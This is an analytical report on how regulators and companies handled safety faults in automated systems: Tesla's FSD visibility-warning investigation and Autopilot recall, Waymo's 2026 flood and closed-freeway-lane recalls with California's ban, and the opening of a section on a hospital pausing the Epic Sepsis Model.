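NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation on April 25, 2024, and opened a recall query the same day. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) reports 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that already had the recall update. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and the agency wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

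In tests with the camera that watches the driver covered, investigators could not find any difference in how the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This doesn't show that the update had no effect when the camera could see the driver. The 20 crashes are also hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven.

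By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls reach so many vehicles, but the figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention. NHTSA seems not to have closed the query by early December 2026. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) confirms that Tesla claimed confidentiality for its entire first answer, so that answer doesn't help outsiders.

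According to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, Tesla has continued to argue to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami accepted only part of that argument, assigning two thirds of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, and one third to Tesla.

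### A warning system for blinded cameras

A car can use a map to identify the road it is on, but it has to assess visibility with its own sensors. Many Teslas once had a forward radar as well as cameras. In mid-2021 Tesla began to rely on cameras alone, and it developed software to detect when the cameras' view was no longer clear enough. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system. It is a runtime monitor that FSD depends on to warn drivers that the car may not detect what is in front of it.

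NHTSA alleges that the system fails to detect degraded visibility and to warn drivers appropriately. The case concerns conditions that the car's equipment cannot correct, such as glare, fog and airborne dust. It generally excludes ordinary rain and darkness, because the car has wipers and headlights.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 28, 2023 | A Tesla on FSD is involved in a fatal crash |
| June 27, 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
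| June 28, 2024 | Tesla begins work on an update to the degradation detection system |
| October 17, 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles |
| March 18, 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million |
| July 2, 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| August 6, 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of them |

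In the fatal crash, the car killed a pedestrian on an Arizona highway while driving into low sun. Tesla reported the crash seven months later. The reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the report was late. The timing of the update suggests that the report prompted Tesla to start work on it, but NHTSA does not say so.

The preliminary evaluation began with four crashes that companies had to report under the standing order. By March 2026 there were nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The agency learned of seven through the standing order or news reports and two from Tesla. None came from an owner's complaint, perhaps because a driver who never saw a warning has no obvious reason to blame the warning system.

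The number of vehicles also rose, from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754, and they now included 2025 and 2026 models. Tesla kept selling FSD during the 17-month preliminary evaluation, as it was allowed to, so the number of drivers who might depend on the warning grew by about a third before the agency decided whether anything was wrong with it.

### Nine crashes and an update

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers had also revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency writes that the incidents "raise concerns" about the system, both as first released and as updated, but it has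 not found a defect across the whole fleet.

Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update may have affected three of them if the cars had had it. By Tesla's estimate, the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. "May have affected" is also a weak claim, because an earlier alert doesn't guarantee that the driver reacts. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

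But the estimate doesn't measure how well the system works in general. All nine drives ended in a crash, so the sample leaves out every drive on which an alert came early enough and the driver took over. The same nine crashes could have happened with a monitor that nearly always fails in glare or with one that rarely does. NHTSA needs to know how often the cars encounter such conditions and what happens each time. As a first step, in July it asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in every driving mode.

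The true number of crashes may also be higher than nine. Tesla said that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes on FSD uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. Labelling matters because a crash report doesn't necessarily mention glare, so somebody has to look at the recording and mark it.

The definition of a crash involving FSD can also exclude relevant crashes from the statistics. According to Senator Markey's office, Tesla's public safety statistics count a crash against FSD if the system was on in the last five seconds before impact. NHTSA uses 30 seconds for the standing order and 15 for the visibility investigation. Suppose a driver in thick fog realizes something is wrong, takes over, and hits a stopped car eight seconds later. NHTSA would count that crash under either definition, but Tesla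 would not.

### Timing an alert

NHTSA's letter of July 2, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), is a good guide to what a reviewer needs to know about a warning system. Several of its questions are about time. For each type of poor visibility, Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise the problem after it first comes into view, how much longer it takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert the system disengages. For each crash, NHTSA also asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

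These intervals add up quickly. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car covers about 29 metres a second. Suppose there is a stopped vehicle ahead in blowing dust. The driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, and the car then slows at 5 m/s². The distance it needs is

29 × 2.5 + 29² / (2 × 5) ≈ 157 metres

The alert therefore has to come at least 5.4 seconds before the car would reach the stopped vehicle. If the system takes two seconds to recognise the dust and another second to raise the alert, the car has to be at least 244 metres from the vehicle when the dust comes into view. If the alert came one second before impact, the car would hit the vehicle before this driver touched the brake, although a log would still contain a detection and an alert.

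A system can also detect a problem without alerting the driver. NHTSA asked Tesla to sort the visibility alerts before each crash into those with sound, those with only a visual message, and those that never reached the driver. If the last group turns out to be large, the software detected the danger but failed to pass the alert on to the driver.

In other requests, NHTSA effectively asks for the limits of the conditions Tesla has tested. It wants the greatest distance at which the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where Tesla has no test results, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from the ideal and why. It must also list the conditions that the system cannot recognise, which is the hardest request to answer in full because Tesla can list only the conditions it has thought of.

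### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

The warning system has had at least two versions, which NHTSA calls the legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. The agency asked for the size of the data sets behind each version and the number of scenes with fog, glare or dust. It also asked how many real problems the software caught, how many it missed, how many false alarms it raised, and how many ordinary scenes it correctly ignored.

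The number of bad-visibility scenes in a test matters as much as the score. If a test set contains 50 dusty scenes, software that misses 5.8% of such scenes would still recognise all 50 about one time in 20. If the same set also contains 10,000 clear scenes, the overall accuracy could be very high whether or not the software recognises the dusty ones.

NHTSA also wants to know where Tesla set the warning threshold and whether the company has changed it. It asked about every public release since April 1, 2023, in which Tesla tried to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking or slowing they caused. For each one, Tesla must explain the method, such as adjusting a threshold or adding training data, and any trade-off it observed.

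Such a change can be reasonable, because ghost braking is dangerous and bad visibility is so rare that most alarms about it may be false. But if a company only raises the threshold, it gets fewer false alarms and misses more real problems. A reviewer who saw only the drop in false alarms would think the system had improved. Better training data might reduce both kinds of error, which is why NHTSA asked for the method as well as the result.

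### The yellow alert

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and what studies Tesla had done on how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. The reasons aren't public. Tesla may have found that the alert appeared so often, and for such minor problems, that drivers were annoyed by the red message and chime and learned to ignore them.

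A silent message on a screen works only if the driver is looking at it. Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road, so even a careful one might miss the message, and the inattentive driver who most needs it may be looking at a phone. The sound or vibration that UN Regulation 157 requires isn't compulsory for Level 2 systems, on the theory that the driver is already paying attention.

NHTSA doubts that the theory holds in these cases. It wrote that the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that the drivers may not have known that FSD could no longer respond to hazards, or that they were responsible for avoiding them. The agency quoted 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each implied that the system is more capable than it is. They included "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all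 conditions". When a user asked whether he was allowed to text while driving on FSD, Musk replied that he was, depending on the surrounding traffic.

On its website, by contrast, Tesla tells customers in smaller print that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. The company can fairly say that it has warned them. But drivers who believe the public statements have no reason to think of fog as a limit, so their judgment is a poor backup for a monitor that misses it. In 2025 Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Tesla with a related worry about a feature that might encourage drowsy people to use FSD, and asked how the company reconciled this with its manuals' instructions to remain attentive and keep both hands on the wheel.

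### "Radar Saves Us" and the case for cameras alone

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras. In July, NHTSA asked for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments related to it. The document's contents are not public, and Electrek is guessing from the title when it assumes that Tesla's analysis showed radar detected what cameras miss.

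In private messages that Electrek's editor later published, Musk agreed that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but wrote that no such radar existed. He thought ordinary radar made the car less safe because the cameras had become so good that adding radar "actually reduces signal/noise". Radar measures distance and speed directly and works in fog and glare, but on a low-resolution unit, a bridge or overhead sign can look like a stopped vehicle. The car then brakes unnecessarily if the software relies on the radar, but the radar adds little if the software always favors the cameras when the two disagree.

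The editor replied that high-resolution radars were already available, and got no answer on that point. Tesla engineers had also reportedly warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Even if Musk was right about ordinary radar, his claim is about average safety across all driving, while the investigation is about the small part of that driving in which cameras work worst.

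Suppose that one mile in 100 has poor visibility, that radar would halve the crash risk on that mile, and that its false alarms would raise the risk on the other 99 by 2%. Radar would make the car safer overall if a mile in poor visibility were more than about four times as dangerous as an ordinary one, since 99 × 2% is roughly four times 50%. These numbers are invented, but the real ones would help a lot in settling the argument, and probably only Tesla could estimate them.

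Radar could also serve as a check on the cameras without controlling the car. A monitor that judges visibility from the camera picture depends on the same cameras that have lost visibility. Radar would fail for other reasons, so the car could alert the driver when radar detected a vehicle that the cameras missed. Radar is generally good at detecting a vehicle ahead, which FSD lost track of or never detected in the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's answers, but it might have helped less with the pedestrian in Arizona.

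On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting", a way of using the camera's signal that it says eliminates the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA mentioned the claim in its closing report on the preliminary evaluation but did not endorse it. The agency later asked for test results, a list of the cars with the feature, and Tesla's assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. The feature could plausibly help when the sun overwhelms an ordinary image, but fog and dust are harder to deal with because they scatter the light before it reaches the camera.

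NHTSA alleges that the system fails to detect reduced camera visibility and warn the driver. It has not alleged that a car without radar is defective. Tesla could answer the allegation with cameras alone if it showed that the monitor detects reduced visibility early enough. A finding that radar would have prevented the crashes would not by itself settle whether the warning was adequate.

### Tesla's answers and the state of the investigation

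Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. The penalty for failing to respond fully is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. At the full daily rate, a single violation would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum.

A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The postponed answers included ones about the individual crashes, the efforts to reduce false alarms and "Radar Saves Us". Answers about alert timing, the yellow alert and the two failsafe versions were still due in August. It is unclear whether Tesla met either deadline.

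By early December 2026 NHTSA had neither closed the engineering analysis nor announced a recall over visibility, so the defect was still an allegation. The agency had said in March it would also examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

One of its questions requires Tesla to state, for every relevant update, whether it intends to file a recall and, if not, why. The answer could matter even if Tesla has already improved the system, because in a recall a maker must describe the defect publicly, notify owners and report how many cars it has fixed, as Waymo has done for software in its driverless taxis. Tesla can send new software to its cars within days, which may prevent crashes long before an investigation ends, but an ordinary update can remove a danger without any public admission that it existed.

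Much of the evidence may stay secret. When NHTSA sent Tesla follow-up questions in July 2025, the company claimed confidentiality for its entire reply, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla has also withheld details from crash reports. In October 2025, two Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and other vehicles struck them, killing both drivers. Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system had been engaged. But *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported that the company blacked out the account of what happened, the software version and the field about the system's operating area. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether either car had left the conditions Tesla designed it for.

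In Europe, approval before sale has not guaranteed public access to safety reviews. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD Supervised in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. In the United States, NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether information in a crash report is confidential. In June 2026, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked the agency to explain by July 6 why it had allowed Tesla's redactions.

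## Waymo in 2026: flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. When one of its cars meets conditions it can't handle, there is no driver to warn, so the software has to respond by itself and the company's staff have to decide whether the rest of the fleet is at risk. Waymo owns all of its driverless cars, so it can keep them all off a road within hours without needing customers to agree.

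In 2026 Waymo's cars drove into floodwater and into freeway lanes closed for construction. The company was usually quick to restrict operations, but it was less good at judging when they could safely resume. It twice made changes meant to keep the cars out of closed freeway lanes, and both times cars entered them again. In November California barred the cars from its freeways.

### The Field Safety Committee and the Safety Board

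Waymo's recall filings mention two internal bodies, the Field Safety Committee and the Safety Board. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains how they work. The committee has members from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams. It reviews reports of possible safety problems from employees, riders, the public and suppliers, and decides whether Waymo should act on them. Urgent reports go to engineers on call day and night who can take all or part of the fleet off the road.

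The board consists of executives from safety, engineering and product, and handles problems that need senior management. According to the 2026 filings, the committee imposes restrictions and the board decides on recalls. Waymo names the departments but not the people, and the membership may have changed since 2020.

The board also approves new software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a 2025 paper by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, describes the process. The expert responsible for each testing method reports on the new version, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the board decides. The board can attach conditions to its approval, such as leaving dense fog out of the operational design domain (ODD) for that version, capping the fleet's mileage, or allowing more driving in one city than in another.

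Waymo sets its targets before each review, but Favarò and colleagues don't publish them. A separate team writes the safety case, so the people who run the tests don't also argue that the tests were adequate. Another internal reviewer then checks the safety case for bias. These arrangements address Leveson's worry that people look for evidence in their own favor, but all the reviewers work for a company that loses money whenever its cars stop.

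One of Waymo's twelve criteria for a new release covers improper stops and strandings, including those near fast roads. The criterion is reasonable, but software that stops whenever it is uncertain will score badly on it.

### A car that slowed down but didn't stop

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, which was a boundary warning, but the car only slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which the company's cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect such water on higher-speed roads.

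Waymo left the cause field blank, so the reason can only be inferred. Slowing down is a sensible first step because a slower car can get closer to the water, collect better sensor data and still stop in time. A car braking at 3 m/s² needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph, but only about 13 metres from 20 mph. Slowing down helps only if the software then makes a second decision and treats continued uncertainty as a reason to stop.

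Cameras and lasers mostly measure the surface of muddy water, not the road beneath it, so the software may have to act on a rough probability. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance that the water is too deep. Stopping is the better choice if driving into deep water is more than 19 times as bad as stopping for a puddle. On a quiet street, a needless stop does very little harm, so the car should clearly stop. On a fast road, another vehicle might hit the stationary car from behind, and a 5% chance may not be enough to justify stopping. Waymo described the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

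Waymo wrote in 2020 that a car caught in an environment it wasn't designed for should not proceed and should instead reach a minimal risk condition. But this rule applies only to conditions that the ODD excludes. The ODD that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025, reproduced in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), covers freeways, all speed limits, and "all rain, fog, and other conditions". It rules out driverless operation only when snow or ice is widespread on the road. On paper, a flooded road in California was therefore inside the ODD, and so was a freeway with roadworks. The delivery robot was in a similar position, because its city had approved it for rain without limiting how heavy the rain could be.

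### Scope restriction as an interim remedy

On the day of the incident, without waiting for new software, Waymo narrowed what it calls the approved scope of operation to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might encounter a flood on a faster road. It applied the restrictions to all 3,791 affected cars that day through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. The Safety Board reviewed the case on April 24 and decided on a recall.

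A scope restriction is fast because it doesn't require anyone to improve the system. Engineers may need weeks to change how a car responds to water and to check that the change doesn't make it stop for every puddle. Keeping cars away from certain roads in a storm takes little more than a forecast and a map. But the cars still respond to water the same way, so a car that reaches deep water at a time or place the company didn't consider risky can still slow down and drive in.

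That seems to have happened within about a month. In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). Suspending service in a whole city is much cruder than closing some roads, but it doesn't require predicting which roads will flood.

Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars could not get through flooded streets during a November storm and caused traffic jams. Cars that block a street are usually less dangerous than cars that drive into deep water, but they can delay an ambulance, and a storm is likely to strand many at once. A final remedy would need to keep cars from both entering deep water and blocking streets.

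In a letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA recorded the scope restriction as an interim measure and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one. Waymo seems not to have reported a final measure by early December. The longer an interim restriction lasts, the more its safety depends on people continuing to apply it. Someone has to keep the maps up to date and watch the forecasts, and managers may be tempted to relax the limits after a dry summer.

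In California, they could do so without asking the DMV. The approved ODD allows Waymo to adjust its cars' operating limits at any time. This makes same-day restrictions possible, which is sensible in an emergency. But it also lets the company remove its own restrictions, as long as it stays within the very broad ODD that the state approved.

### Closed lanes in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Also on April 20, the Field Safety Committee began meeting about Waymo cars in Phoenix that had driven past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones. The dates up to June in this timeline come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later ones come from the DMV, Waymo's statements and press reports.

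| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 | A car enters a freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
| April 19 | Five more entries in Phoenix |
| April 20 | The Field Safety Committee begins a series of meetings and restricts freeway driving |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| June 1 | The Safety Board asks for more information |
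| June 8 | The board decides on a recall |
| June 16 | Waymo starts to install new software |
| June 25 | Waymo starts to return to freeways |
| June 29 | All driverless cars have the new software |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
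| November 19 | Waymo files two more recalls |

The filing lists no action between the entry on April 11 and the committee's meeting nine days later, which followed five more entries in one day. A single car in a closed lane was a sign that the same software might make the same mistake at similar closures, though it may have looked like a freak event.

Waymo did not disclose the extent of the April restriction or when it ended. The restriction lasted until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, and by May 18 its cars were driving on Bay Area freeways. That day, seven of them drove between the cones separating the closed lanes from the open one.

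The committee restricted freeway driving again within a day, and the company announced that it was taking its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 about how the cars performed around construction zones, and decided on a recall a week later. This delay probably did no harm, because the cars were already off the freeways and workers there weren't exposed to them while the board waited.

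But the public learned of the problem late. The Phoenix entries apparently involved no crash, so the federal standing order on crash reporting would not have required Waymo to report them. Waymo reported the recall to the regulator on June 12, almost eight weeks after the day the five cars entered the construction zones (NHTSA, 2026).

In the June 17 version of its report, Waymo promised software improvements and additional procedures, and said it would update the report once it had deployed them. It began returning to freeways on June 25 but didn't describe the finished remedy until July 2. US law doesn't require NHTSA to approve a remedy before a company uses it, so Waymo could return without the agency agreeing that the cars were ready.

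### What the two sets of changes covered

In Phoenix, the cars had failed to recognize signs at ramps leading to planned closures. Waymo responded in part by keeping better track of freeway closures. This was a reasonable fix for the Phoenix problem, since Waymo can presumably route its cars around closures it knows about beforehand.

It was less suited to what happened in the Bay Area, where the cars were already on the freeway and drove into the closed lanes from the lane next to them. Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both. A car that swerves between cones to avoid a truck may have detected the cones, so tests of cone recognition would not reveal that the software gives them too little priority.

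The June software dealt with both causes. According to Waymo, it recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. The company also improved how it identified planned closures and made its remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo explained in its 2020 account that these assistants cannot drive the car. They respond to requests from the software about what it has detected, so their help may come too late if the software detects nothing unusual.

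Waymo's filing contains no test results for either return to freeway driving. The company may well have had them, since the board had asked for more data and Waymo routinely tests its software in simulation. Outsiders can only compare the description of the fix with later events. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The region and general type of failure were the same as in May, so this time Waymo cannot easily argue that it was working on a different problem. The cars may have met a layout of cones, lights or vehicles that the tests did not include.

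The November 6 incident was more clearly outside what the June changes covered. Highway Patrol vehicles were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them, and a Waymo tried to pass them. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

It takes a lot of evidence to show that a fix of this kind works. Suppose Waymo wants to be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they pass. If the closures are a random sample of those the cars will meet, the company needs to observe n of them without a single entry, where

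0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

The roughly 3,000 closures need to be different ones, because all the cars run much the same software and a layout that misleads one car will probably mislead the next. A hundred cars driving correctly past the same construction site are therefore closer to one test than to a hundred. The 16 entries in the timeline happened on only four days.

Waymo could collect some of this evidence by varying the cones, lighting and surrounding traffic in simulation, and by having people supervise the cars on real freeways. Both methods take time, and simulation covers only the layouts that engineers think of. The June return came 17 days after the board's recall decision. That may be enough time to correct an identified fault, but it is a short time to find out what else could lead a car into a closed lane.

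### California's ban

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, six days after the Burlingame entries. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department concluded that the company's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction covers both the commercial service and driverless testing permits. The DMV publicly confirmed the restriction on November 17.

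By then, Waymo had restricted freeway driving elsewhere too. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, it had been using freeways in two areas in California and in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The company deserves some credit for treating the problem as a software problem shared by all its cars rather than a dispute with one state. However, its own committee had imposed the restrictions in April and May, whereas in November the first known restriction came from a regulator.

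The terms for lifting the restrictions also became stricter during the year. The April restriction was to last until Waymo had made certain changes, so Waymo could have resumed driving without knowing whether the changes had worked. The May restriction was to last until Waymo had identified the causes and addressed them. The DMV's restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates to someone outside the company that it has taken effective corrective action.

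Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This demand covers more than the failures of early November, which makes sense after two rounds of changes that each followed the latest failure. It is also vague, because the department hasn't put a number on "reliably" or given a timetable. If the department sets a standard only after seeing Waymo's results, both sides could argue about what counts as a pass.

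Waymo can still drive on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect the proof that way. A specialist can intervene if the car heads for the cones, and each intervention gives Waymo a test result at less risk to road crews than a driverless trial.

The DMV can restrict a permit much faster than NHTSA can force a recall, but it acted late in the sequence of events. Its spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that restrictions and corrective actions followed the May entries, and that the November incidents came after those measures. It is unclear whether the DMV tested the corrective actions before the cars returned in June.

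The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates Waymo's passenger service, approved the company's updated safety plan on August 14, between the June return and the November entries (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Waymo needed this approval to serve a larger area and use a new vehicle. But the plan covers how the company looks after passengers, such as by helping them during an interrupted trip, so its approval was not evidence that the cars would stay out of closed lanes. A passenger who knew that one state agency had approved the vehicles' ODD and another had approved the safety plan could easily have assumed that somebody had checked for that.

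A new power in California might also help: local emergency officials can now declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or stay out of, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Planned lane closures aren't emergencies, but highway agencies know about them in advance. If the agencies sent driverless-car companies the exact lanes and times, cars could avoid most closures without having to recognize cones. They would still have to recognize closures that started early, moved during the night or were missing from the data.

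### The November recalls and the school buses

On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One is for driving in closed freeway lanes. Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving, and it was still working on a remedy, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) put the number of such entries at 11. If that is right, the recall concerns more than the incidents involving three cars near Burlingame.

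The other recall concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker is directing traffic by hand. A Waymo followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer, and there was a collision. The company finished updating the cars' software on November 6, before it filed the recall.

Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the bus had turned off the lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo had already installed new software in all the affected cars when it filed the report in December 2025.

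In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into whether the school-bus update had failed. It had used the same procedure to examine Tesla's Autopilot remedy. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. This is a serious sign that the update did not solve the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the period after it was probably much longer than the period before and the fleet had grown. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period and how many they passed.

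Like the car in the flood, the cars at the school buses reacted at first, but they then drove on too soon. The software would have passed a test that ended once the car had detected the bus and stopped. The tester also needs to check that the car stays stopped until the danger has passed, including when another vehicle hides the bus or the officer for a few seconds.

On the day it filed, Waymo could report that every affected car had the update. As with Tesla's Autopilot recall, that didn't show whether the remedy worked. The only evidence of that came from how the cars behaved around school buses over the following months.

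### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has described the freeway episodes as largely isolated incidents. It also says its driverless miles have involved 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, compared with human drivers. These figures are the strongest part of its defense, because a technology that prevented most injuries could do a lot of good even if it sometimes made mistakes that few people would make.

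Waymo's published comparison with human drivers uses benchmarks for surface streets, according to a footnote in its January 2026 letter to the CPUC. Freeways have higher speeds, fewer pedestrians and different kinds of crash, so results from city streets may not apply there and don't establish how safe the cars are around closed freeway lanes.

Even a good comparison for freeways could hide a serious problem in a rare condition. Suppose a fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on 999 miles out of every 1,000, but on the remaining mile, in closed lanes, it crashes 50 times as often as the human average. Its overall rate, relative to the human one, is

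0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 50 ≈ 0.23

The fleet would still have 77% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still pose a large danger to people in some places. In a construction zone, those people include workers on foot, who did not choose to ride in a driverless car.

Waymo also pointed out that the recent entries on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, but the sample is small. Even if none of the 16 entries in the timeline led to a crash, the chance of a crash per entry could be as high as about 17%, at the 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is greater because the calculation treats the entries as independent, and most of them came in clusters. Waymo stopped freeway driving in response to the entries, so this is not a plain case of the normalization of deviance seen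 at NASA. Still, a record of harmless entries would be a poor reason to resume freeway driving.

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo write that a company needs both overall measures, such as crash rates, and evidence that its cars behave acceptably in particular situations. By that standard, a good crash record cannot replace evidence about how the cars handle construction closures.

The recalls themselves can also be read in Waymo's favor. Waymo presented the November ones as a way "to strengthen how the Waymo Driver navigates" closed lanes and intersections. Because Waymo owns its cars, a recall requires no letters to owners or visits to a dealer. It amounts to a change in software or operations, with a public record of the reason. On this view, a company that files many recalls may be more open than one that fixes similar faults without announcing them. NHTSA asked Tesla whether its visibility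 updates should have been recalls, which shows why such openness is valuable.

This is a fair reason not to rank companies by the number of recalls they file, but it is weaker when the recalls concern the same fault. The June and November freeway recalls both involve cars that enter closed lanes and keep driving, and NHTSA is now asking whether the school-bus remedy failed too. Finding and repairing new faults is routine for any complicated system, but a repair that fails after the company returns to the same conditions suggests that its test for resuming service there was too weak.

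The crash record does matter in deciding how far a restriction should go. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on surface streets, removing them would probably lead to more injuries, because many passengers would ride with human drivers instead. Nobody has shown that the cars are much safer on freeways, but they may be, in which case the ban makes travel less safe. California barred the cars from freeways but let them continue on surface streets, where Waymo's comparison with human drivers applies.

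## A hospital's sepsis alarm during Covid-19

Unlike Waymo, which develops the software in its cars and can repair a fault itself, hospitals buy much of their prediction software. When a model goes wrong, they can often do little except change its settings or switch it off. In April 2020, a few weeks into the Covid-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned staff of possible sepsis.

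Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors try to treat it early, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a risk score from a patient's electronic record and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold. Its maker, Epic Systems, is the leading US supplier of hospital record systems. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the model since 2017. The model did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and hospitals did not have to report its failures to any central body.

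### The nurses' complaints and the committee's decision

Nurses warned that the model was producing too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after it admitted its first Covid-19 patient, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). The hospital's clinical AI governing committee made the decision, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine.

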